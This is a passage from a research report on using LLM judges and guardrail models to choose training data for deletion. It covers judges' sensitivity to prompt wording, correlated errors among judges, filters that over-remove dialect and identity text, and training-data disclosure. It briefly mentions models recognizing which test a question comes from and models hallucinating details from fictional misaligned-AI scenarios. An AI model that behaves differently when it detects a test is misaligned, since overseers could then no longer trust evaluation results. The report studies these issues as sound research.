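| Judge | Verdicts changed on rerunning the same prompt | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
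| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The last column is the best evidence that judges respond to the policy they are given. Of 516 changed verdicts, all but one went from unsafe to safe, as they should when a policy becomes more lenient. This seems to contradict Alloula and colleagues, who found that verdicts changed little even under a definition that was simply stricter. The difference may be partly because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many records that people had labeled differently under strict and lenient standards, so more verdicts were likely to change. Although the verdicts changed in the right direction, the same switch changed DeepSeek's more than twice as often as Claude Haiku's, so at least one of the two models changed too many or too few.

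Some rewordings had larger effects than the average. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the background rate, and rearranging the syntax changed 10.4% of Gemini's. For the four smaller judges, between 18% and 43% of the verdict changes in the rewriting tests were on clear cases, after a rewrite that kept the policy's meaning.

GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge, was at least as stable under rewording as under reruns, so stronger models may solve the problem of sensitivity to rewording. But Weng and colleagues also found that a judge's stability depends on the policy, so a developer can't rely on a score published for a different one. GPT-5.4-mini was the most stable of the four smaller judges under their main policy and the least stable under a second.

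### Other criteria and other languages

Some kinds of harm leave more room for interpretation than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judge models assess a chatbot's answers to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions, including whether each answer was safe, helpful or a refusal. The researchers then translated everything from English into five other languages.

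Krippendorff's alpha was used to measure agreement, with 1 being perfect and 0 being what chance would produce. The six judges scored 0.60 on whether English answers about violence or crime were safe. They scored −0.04 on whether advice was safe, and their agreement on advice was no better than chance in any language. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give it, and the other judges mostly disagreed. Llama Guard's category of "specialized advice" raises the same issue. A judge prompt that only asks whether an answer is safe leaves each judge model to decide whether financial advice from a chatbot is a harm in itself.

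The same judge could also give different verdicts in different languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled one answer unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, but labeled the English original safe although it lacked them too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that a judge's safety labels differed from people's by more than 5% in six of ten languages. Outside safety, *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that changing the language reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of judges' verdicts on which of two answers was better. All four judges in that study were most accurate in English.

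### An illustration with 1,000 outputs

As an illustration, suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs and uses the ones that a judge calls harmful as targets. If the judge behaved as Zhang's did with DeepSeek V3, one wording would give 133 targets and another 375. At least 242 of those 375, or about 65%, would be there only because of the wording.

If a citizens' panel writes a definition that should change 150 of the 1,000 verdicts, and the judge changes only 50, at least 100 of the changes the panel wanted will not happen. Readers of the developer's report might have no way to tell.

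Wording can also change which kind of harm is most common in the target set. The next table illustrates this with invented counts for 250 copyright answers and 750 others, chosen to match the size of the shifts in Zhang's study.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright answers flagged | 10 | 109 |
| Other answers flagged | 50 | 70 |
| Size of target set | 60 | 179 |
| Copyright share | 17% | 61% |

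As in the toy example with insults and medical advice, a different mix of targets can put a different training example at the top of the ranking. Two prompts with the same definition of harm but different wording could therefore lead the developer to delete different examples.

### More judges, more wordings

Adding judges is the obvious remedy for one judge's quirks, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, together they carry about as much information as

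$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. On 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60 and were worth about 1.4. Their majority vote matched the dataset's labels 68% of the time, slightly less than the three judges' average of 71%. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five smaller ones was worth 3.1 judges and matched the labels 71.3% of the time. That was the best of the panels, but it took eleven models to do about as well as the average member of the panel of three.

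Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar result on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families were about as informative as two independent judges, and the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel. On one dataset, the judges were right only 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

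Shared errors are a bigger problem when people disagree about the definition. If every judge model learned a similar idea of safety from its developer, the panel will agree on verdicts that contradict the written definition, and the agreement will look like evidence that those verdicts are correct. If the judges learned different ideas, as seems to be the case for financial advice, a majority vote just picks the most common one.

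A developer could instead give one judge the definition in several wordings. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried five wordings on tasks such as grading summaries and conversations. The judges' verdicts varied between wordings far more than those of human annotators given the same prompts. When the researchers accepted only scores that more than half of the wordings agreed on, the correlation with human scores was between 0.55 and 0.63, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording. Part of that gain may come from leaving out hard cases, since more than half of the wordings agreed only 59% of the time.

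On yes-or-no tasks, the original wording matched the majority in 94.7% of cases, which suggests that extra wordings would add little to a plain harmful-or-harmless verdict. Zhang's copyright results are a reason not to rely on that. Using several wordings takes little extra work and shows which outputs are sensitive to phrasing, but it can't fill a gap in the definition. If none of 12 prompts specifies whether a paraphrase counts as copying, the majority verdict depends on which 12 prompts somebody happened to write.

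### Steerable judges and human checks

Choosing a judge for its ability to follow different definitions of harm addresses the problem more directly. Ordinary guardrail models are poor candidates because they can't apply a new policy without retraining (*BARRED*, 2026). Models that read the policy each time can apply a new one, but they are somewhat less accurate and need more computing. Training on many different policies seems to help. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing image guardrails became unreliable when the policy changed, and improved on them by training a model to handle such changes. But *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written policies to a guardrail's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test with similar policies and made little difference on two other tests. A judge may therefore learn the policies in its training set without learning to follow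 an unusual one from a citizens' panel.

A developer should test the judge on the definition of harm it will be given. People could select 100 outputs for which the new definition requires a different verdict from the ordinary one, and 100 for which it doesn't. When given the new definition, a good judge changes its verdicts on the first 100 and keeps them on the rest. The developer needs to count the changes in both groups, because a judge that answered at random would change about half its verdicts and could seem very responsive to the new definition if only the first group were counted.

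Of these remedies, only human checks bring in judgments from outside the models. Pan, Xia and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the rubric doesn't decide. In the illustration, if the larger target set contained the smaller one, the two wordings would disagree about 119 outputs. At Rastogi and colleagues' rate of pay, five people could judge each output for a total of about $270. They should also see a random sample of the outputs on which all the wordings and judges agreed, since a bias shared by the models would never produce a disagreement.

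The outcome can depend on who does the checking. Pan, Xia and colleagues applied a fixed rule to people's ratings of individual qualities, such as helpfulness, to predict which of two answers each person preferred overall. The rule contradicted the person's preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used their own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average of other people's ratings. If disabled people write the definition of harm and the developer's staff resolve the disputed cases, the staff could follow the definition faithfully and still reach verdicts that its writers reject.

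Whoever resolves a dispute should write down the reason. If the checkers decide that a close paraphrase of a song counts as copying, the developer can add that rule to the judge prompt and grade the outputs again. If the judge follows the rule, this settles all cases of that kind, whereas adding more judges would only have produced a vote on each one.

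## Whose writing the filters remove

When a filter or a judge model makes a mistake, or settles a disputed case, somebody's text drops out of the training data. Several research teams have counted whose text content filters and guardrail models remove, but none of the studies below audited a behavior-driven filter. Their results are still relevant because developers use the same models to pick target outputs and grade results. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), for example, a toxicity classifier determined which outputs counted as toxic, and the researchers then used influence functions to find the training examples behind them. If such a classifier mistakes a dialect for abuse, harmless answers in that dialect will end up among the targets, and ordinary examples of the dialect may rank high for removal. Averaging over many targets might instead cancel out the mistake, so researchers have to test which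 happens.

The studies also measure two different losses. Some measure the removal of text written in a dialect, which gives some evidence about who the writers are. Others measure the removal of text that mentions a group, which anyone could have written.

### A blocklist and a dialect

The makers of C4, the cleaned web collection that Li and colleagues later mixed with 4chan text, dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages into 50 topic clusters in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Using a model to identify dialect, they found that the list had removed an estimated 42% of pages in African American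 English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

Among pages that mentioned an identity, the filter was most likely to remove those that mentioned a sexual orientation. When the researchers read a sample of the removed pages, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay". Those are real losses, but by the same figures, most of the removed pages contained the kind of material the list was meant to catch.

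Skewed labels can have a similar effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. People who labeled tweets were less likely to call one offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

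Newer filters still have this problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove text in African American Language (the paper's term for the dialect) than text in the English associated with white Americans.

Deas and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the 42%. Dodge and colleagues had relied on a dialect model trained on tweets, and Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check the texts it picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts the model labeled with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those it labeled with the highest. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so the 42% describes a mixture of dialect and junk. The blocklist probably does remove the dialect disproportionately, even if the 42% may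 be inaccurate, because a separate tool that detects grammatical features found that the blocklist had made every one of them rarer.

The blocklist also did some of what its makers wanted, since texts that the speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped were less common in the filtered version of C4. But the three speakers agreed no better than chance about which texts were stereotyped, so consulting speakers of the dialect would not have produced a single clear list of pages to delete.

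### Seven filters and four groups of people

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared filters on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of today's pretraining data. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could look up in Wikidata, a public database. They divided these people by gender and by origin, Western or "post-colonial". "Post-colonial" also covers minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

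| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

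The first five filters, which target harm, removed a larger share of the mentions of women, though the difference is negligible for Perspective. The results show no consistent pattern by origin. The C4 blocklist removed a larger share of the mentions of Western people, while the slur list removed a larger share of the mentions of post-colonial people.

The last two filters drop pages that don't resemble a trusted source. They removed more from men than from women, and far more text overall than the other filters. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. At the rates in the table, the C4 blocklist would reduce that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. A developer who used both would probably increase women's share. A quality filter is still not a substitute for a harm filter, because the OpenWebText filter kept 69.3% of the sentences that the harm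 filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

The word lists matched some text that had nothing to do with harm. The most common matches for the C4 blocklist included "dick", which is also a man's name, and the most common for the slur list included "married to". Other removals were closer to what the filters' designers intended. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't one of the five most common occupations in the unfiltered sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad but point out that it makes particular kinds of people scarcer in the data. Their method leaves out nearly everyone, because it covers only people with a Wikidata entry.

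### Adding guardrail models

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also searches for nationalities and words such as "transgender", so it covers people who aren't famous. It tests four filters and three guardrail models on sentences from Common Crawl. Three of the filters come from the earlier study, and the fourth, HateBERT, is a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrail models are Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which its makers trained on a research benchmark with 66 categories of harm. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged.

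| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
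| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The C4 blocklist and all three guardrail models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. The slur list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often, because its slurs mostly target other groups. The same four systems flagged sentences mentioning women more often than sentences mentioning men. For non-binary people, the paper's text and its table give conflicting figures.

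These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they can't show how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed. Suppose a web sample has 1,000 sentences about group A and 1,000 about group B. Together, the filters flag 100 of the sentences about A and 300 of those about B, and the C4 blocklist flags 77 and 145 of these. Measured as in the table, the blocklist's rate is 77% for A and 48% for B. Yet it would remove 7.7% of all the sentences about A and 14.5% of those about B.

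The selection may also partly explain the guardrail models' results. Qwen3Guard's rate is within nine points of the C4 blocklist's in every column. Most of the words tallied for that blocklist are sexual, so the guardrail models may be reacting more to sexual vocabulary than to the group a sentence mentions. Comparing sentences that differ only in the group they name would separate the two explanations.

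The Central American figures are the most extreme and need the most caution. The paper reports only that every region had at least 50 sentences, but rates of 0.2% and 0.4% can't both arise from fewer than about 440, so a tiny sample doesn't explain the figures. However, 99.3% of the sentences contained a word from the C4 blocklist. Most were probably sexual, and many could have come from one website that repeats a nationality in its listings. If so, the paper's error margins are too narrow, because they treat each sentence as independent. Llama Guard's 95.9% figure is very weak evidence of how it would treat a news report from Guatemala.

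### What the guardrail models look for

The three guardrail models often differed in what they classified as unsafe. Cohen's kappa was 0.60 between Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

Stranisci and colleagues also ran the guardrail models on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Each model classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe (roughly 1.5% to 4%). Intellectual property made up 34.7% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts, and privacy made up 33.9%. Three quarters of MD-Judge's fell under "representation and toxicity". Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts (24.0%) and politically sensitive topics (22.8%). A behavior-driven filter could start by searching for the sources of copied text, insults or political claims, depending on which model is used to pick the targets.

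Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines Qwen3Guard's political category fairly narrowly, as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Other developers define the category more broadly. *SingGuard* (2026) includes advocacy of fundamental change to a political system, illegal protests, and "malicious caricature" of political leaders. Under that definition, the rude poem near the top of Goodfire's ranking could count as political harm if its subject held office.

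Even a narrow definition is hard to apply to a single sentence. One sentence in the audit accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners for a voter drive. None of the filters flagged it, but all three guardrail models did. The annotators kept it because they thought removing it would lose a political view.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases where people or policies may differ. To find these cases, its developers trained versions of the model on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and applied the label where the versions classified the text differently. They didn't ask people who disagreed, so the label marks text near the model's boundary between safe and unsafe, which may not be where the public disagrees. Stranisci and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe in their main comparison, and that choice accounts for some of Qwen3Guard's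 high unsafe rates.

A definition of harm that suits one place may not suit another, even in the same language. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) note in *TWGuard* that people in Singapore and Taiwan may expect different verdicts on prompts about same-sex marriage. They identify regional political vocabulary as one of the main difficulties for existing guardrail models. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 Taiwanese prompts, and the resulting model had 94.9% fewer false alarms than its strongest rival on their test. Local labels can evidently change a model's verdicts a great deal, but local people have to supply them.

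### What people would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues had annotators read 500 of the sentences and say whether they would remove each one and what harm keeping or removing it could do. Asking about both kinds of harm is better than asking only whether a text is toxic. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrail models flagged.

The study coded their reasons by topic. The table lists the main reason on each side, with the number of sentences.

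| Topic | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats people as sexual goods | 41 | Keeps sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Racial objectification | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Preserves a viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behavior | 35 | Practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

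The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence describing how doctors examine warts, and Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial. An annotator objected that removing it would deprive people with warts of health information. This looks like a clear mistake by the systems. Text about sex work was harder to judge. Annotators gave reasons for removing one advertisement, because it objectifies sex workers, and for keeping a similar one, because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

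The two percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for the whole web. The only two annotators were undergraduate linguistics students interning with the research team. They gave the same verdict 85% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was a moderate 0.46. The researchers also deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guardrail models disagreed. Such a sample has fewer clear cases, so a system that caught obvious abuse would get less credit for it. Still, the result is in line with earlier evidence. Ngo and colleagues' evaluators found 83% of their filter's proposed removals harmless.

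Labels from members of the affected communities give a better test of one narrow question, whether a filter can tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted group have reclaimed. At least five people from the relevant community had labeled each post, and they considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, and nearly every derogatory one too. This is a harsh test, because WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not standalone posts. But a developer who runs it over training documents is also using it on text it wasn't built to check.

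None of the systems reliably agreed with the community. Agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.30, and was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. General-purpose models as a group did no better than models built for moderation. Chance and Chang also tried adding a sentence to the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's guardrail model, to tell it that reclaimed language is not a violation. This helped somewhat, lowering the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses. But it also lowered the estimate by 0.06 for derogatory uses, so the change would let more real abuse through.

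### What unequal flagging proves

A filter can flag one group's text more often without treating that group's text any differently. Let $b$ be the share of text about a group that is harmful, $t$ the share of harmful text that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless text that it flags by mistake. The flag rate is

$$F = t\,b + f\,(1-b)$$

If two groups have the same $t$ and $f$, and $t$ is larger than $f$, the group with the larger $b$ has the higher flag rate. The next table uses invented numbers, with $t$ at 80% and $f$ at 4% for both groups.

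| Per 1,000 sentences | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 40 | 160 |
| Harmless but flagged | 38 | 32 |
| All flagged | 78 | 192 |

The filter flags sentences about B about two and a half times as often as sentences about A, although it wrongly removes slightly fewer sentences about B. This could easily happen on the real web, where abusers write about the people they abuse and pornography sites sort women by nationality. Higher flag rates for text about transgender people and women therefore don't alone prove that the filters wrongly flag harmless text about them.

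To show that, researchers need to compare mistakes on text that people have judged harmless. Chance and Chang's study does this for slurs. Stranisci and colleagues report human verdicts by system and topic, not by group, so the verdicts can't be combined with their flag rates. The calculation also requires someone to decide which sentences are harmful, and a group that considers the label wrong will dispute $b$ too.

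Correct removals can also do harm. In the example, the filter deletes 19.2% of the sentences about B and 7.8% of those about A. If the two groups started with equal amounts of text, the model will see less about B than about A. This may benefit B, since most of the deleted sentences were harmful, but the model may have needed some of them to learn to recognize abuse of B. Neither of the Stranisci audits involved training a model on the filtered text, so their results don't show which effect occurs.

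Counting only false alarms can hide a filter's failures, because a filter that never flags anything in a language raises no false alarms but also gives that language's speakers no protection. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on pairs of harmful texts and harmless look-alikes. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system told them apart less well than a native speaker. They also found that if researchers report only false alarms, the language in which a system performs worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly.

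Guardrail models can wrongly flag a group's own writing and also miss text that harms the group. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that guardrail models detect hateful and toxic text accurately but often miss stereotypes about groups. Stereotyping was also the most common harm that disabled annotators found in chatbot answers. A developer who uses a guardrail model to choose targets might delete reclaimed slurs and keep polite text that teaches a model to pity people.

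Nobody can work out a behavior-driven filter's skew from its guardrail model alone, because attribution adds its own mistakes. In the harder test by Jiao and colleagues, the refusals that misled attribution methods barely affected Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The experiment with different groups' targets on the OLMo 2 data could measure the skew with a few additions. Researchers would include one target set chosen by a guardrail model, then count how many examples in each list of deletions mention a given group or use a given dialect. They would compare those counts with those from random removal, and have members of the group read a sample of the deleted examples to see how many were harmless.

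## What disclosure would let outsiders check and contest

People who disagree about who should choose the target outputs can agree that outsiders should be able to see the choice, but they differ on how much outsiders need to see and when. A defender of developer control may accept a short report afterward, while a regulator needs enough detail to inspect the work. A public panel has to see the choices before they take effect, and people who think developers delete too much want to read the deleted text.

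### What developers publish now

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and training sets before they ran their comparison of filters. They found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out:

- using only authoritative sources
- selecting pages by a signal such as votes on Reddit
- quality filters
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and similar rules
- blocklists of web addresses
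- human review
- the company's own safety policy

None of the eight approaches covers removing an example because of its effect on a model. The survey found no mention of any approach for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

Most developers didn't release the scripts needed to repeat their filtering. Google's report on its Gemma models covers the subject in one short paragraph, which mentions "both heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Readers can't tell from this which classifiers Google used, how it defined harm or how much text it deleted. C4, by contrast, was released in filtered and unfiltered versions, so outsiders can study what the blocklist removed.

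*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and only nine stayed the same. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

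Three of the questions concern filtering: which methods a company uses to turn the data it acquires into training data, what each method is for, and how the company carries it out. Midjourney and Mistral earned no points in the part of the index about how companies build their models, so they failed all three. Anthropic must have failed them too, because it earned at most three points in that part, and its score for data acquisition accounts for all of them. IBM passed every question in that part, so a commercial developer can answer them.

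Companies scored an average of 67% for transparency about their rules for model behavior, but only 15% for transparency about the properties of their training data. Some companies also publish reports late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's delay in documenting Gemini 2.5 drew scrutiny from British lawmakers.

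Being able to download a model isn't enough for outsiders to check how its training data was filtered. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Companies trace behavior to training data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* cites a 2025 finding by Anthropic that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. Few people would object to fixing that, but a general statement about filtering would not be enough for outsiders to tell whether a company had fixed a problem like this or removed a political opinion.

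### What two disclosure laws cover

The European Commission has issued a template for the training-data summary that the EU's AI Act requires. In it, developers list their main data sources and describe in general terms how they avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, for example with keywords or classifiers. They don't have to reveal trade secrets or details of their internal practices. Most of the disputed material in the earlier examples, such as crude fan fiction and rude poems, is legal, so a developer could remove it without saying so in that part of the summary.

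California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why. The requirement also covers legal text. A statement like "We filtered the data to make the model safer" might be enough to comply.

Neither law requires developers to publish target outputs, judge prompts or deleted examples. Both cover the data a developer trains on, so they mostly don't cover text that a filter removed beforehand.

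The EU's voluntary code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation they keep for regulators. When Wan and colleagues finished their index, seven of the 13 companies had signed the full code, xAI had signed part of it, and five, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, hadn't signed.

### A record for each filtering run

A more useful disclosure would describe one filtering run in enough detail for outsiders to question it. The table lists what that description should contain and compares it with Goodfire's web article on the OLMo 2 filter.

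| Item | Published for OLMo 2 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target outputs and who chose them | 8,000 candidate prompts and the rule that kept 150 | Number kept from each of the 20 categories |
| Test prompts | All 120 | – |
| Judge model and version | GPT-5-mini | Exact version |
| Full judge prompt | Prompts for ranking training pairs | Prompt for grading the models' answers |
| Threshold | Any score above zero, for choosing targets | Score at which a test answer counts as harmful |
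| Number removed | 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 of 378,000 pairs | – |
| Sample of removed items | Summaries of the five top-ranked pairs, with links | Random sample |
| Removal rates by group | – | All |
| Results under a second judge | – | All |

Goodfire also compared its filter with random removal, and any such record should include that comparison. Its article discloses far more than the Gemma paragraph, and the training data and both versions of the model are public, so an outsider with enough computing power could reconstruct much of what the article leaves out. If a company's data is private, outsiders can't do that, so the company's own record would have to be complete.

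If a developer publishes the exact wording of its judge prompts, outsiders can contest specific scoring decisions, which they couldn't do if it said only that it "used a safety classifier". To rank training pairs by toxicity, Goodfire asked GPT-5-mini for a score from "0 (safe) to 100 (extremely harmful)". The prompt doesn't define toxicity or harm, so GPT-5-mini's scores depended on its own interpretation of those terms. Goodfire also tried a longer prompt that gives higher scores to answers that are harmful and follow instructions closely. One of its examples is a mock-medieval insult to someone called Tobi, which gets 85 out of 100. A person who considers this a harmless joke can object to that example and propose a lower score.

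The five top-ranked pairs are a poor guide to the other 29,995, because a ranking puts its strongest matches first. Reviewers should see a random sample, plus some pairs from just above and below the cutoff, where a small change in the target could reverse the decision. Suppose they read 300 removed pairs chosen at random and agree with every removal. If 1% of all the removals were mistakes, the chance of finding none would be

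$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The reviewers could therefore be about 95% confident that the true share of mistakes is below 1%. Among 30,000 removals, that still allows for almost 300 mistakes, and all of them could involve the same small group. If 1% of the removed pairs mention that group, the sample will contain only about three of those pairs. A developer that reports removal rates by group should provide a separate sample for each group.

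The second set of results should come from a judge model made by a different developer, grading the same answers with the same prompt. Agreement between the two judges wouldn't prove that the reported improvement is real, but a large disagreement would be a sign that it depends on the choice of judge.

### Describing the data in readable concepts

Even a good sample may not reveal what thousands of deleted examples have in common. The forecasting method by Bhalla and colleagues can help, because it describes a preference dataset in concepts people can read.

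They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, which often respond to something recognizable, such as bold type or religious doctrine. They combine features that tend to occur together into concepts. They also group the preference pairs, in one view by what the prompts are about and in another by which concepts appear in the answers. For a group of pairs $G$ and a concept $m$, they compute

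$$\Delta_{G,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in G} u_{i,m} \; - \; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin G} u_{i,m}$$

where $u_{i,m}$ is positive if the concept is stronger in the accepted answer of pair $i$ and negative if it is stronger in the rejected one.

Suppose the concept is refusal and the group is 1,000 questions about medication, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. A pair of answers scores 1 if only the accepted one refuses, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. If 500 pairs score 1 and 200 score −1, the group's average is 0.3. If the average for the rest of the data is −0.1, the difference is 0.4. The dataset as a whole would probably make the model refuse less often, so someone who saw only the overall figure would miss that it would also teach the model to refuse questions about medication.

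Goodfire, which is building the method into a product, has put an interactive viewer for the Dolci data online. It lists the strongest combinations of group and concept, with examples of each. A developer could publish the same kind of description for the examples a filter removes.

Related methods could describe the people and models that do the judging. *What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) looks for readable features that explain the answer preferences of judge models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Publishing a profile of the judge's preferences alongside the judge prompt would be useful, because a judge doesn't always apply the definition it receives.

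The descriptions have limits as evidence. The forecasts had an R² of 0.9 in the view that starts with concepts in the answers, but 0.58 in the view that starts with particular kinds of prompt, where many groups contain only about 0.1% of the data. Bhalla and colleagues used features from the autoencoder to measure both the predicted and the actual changes, so a harm that the autoencoder doesn't represent wouldn't show up in these figures.

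GPT-5-mini writes the group descriptions, and a description can contain a judgment. The paper describes one group as "taboo and illicit fiction requests". That description could cover a joke in bad taste as well as a story that conceals instructions for a crime, and people might want to keep the joke. A developer who publishes these descriptions should also publish random examples from each group.

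People who reject a behavior may also be unable to stop a model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four behaviors tied to particular prompts: flattery about physics, the fish stories, recognizing which test a question comes from, and invented links on sensitive topics. Only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. The model still tended to write the fish stories after they deleted the examples, perhaps because the data for an earlier stage of fine-tuning contained more of them.

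Suppressing one behavior can also suppress others. When the researchers targeted a single kind of formatting, such as bold type, many of their methods also reduced tables, emoji and other formatting. A panel that voted against one concept might lose others it wanted to keep, so developers should test for such side effects and report them before the panel's final decision.

Adjusting the training reward increased refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly without adding needless refusals. People can use readable concepts to change this behavior, but a stronger adjustment has a larger effect, so they would also have to agree on its strength.

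### Dangerous text, gaming and privacy

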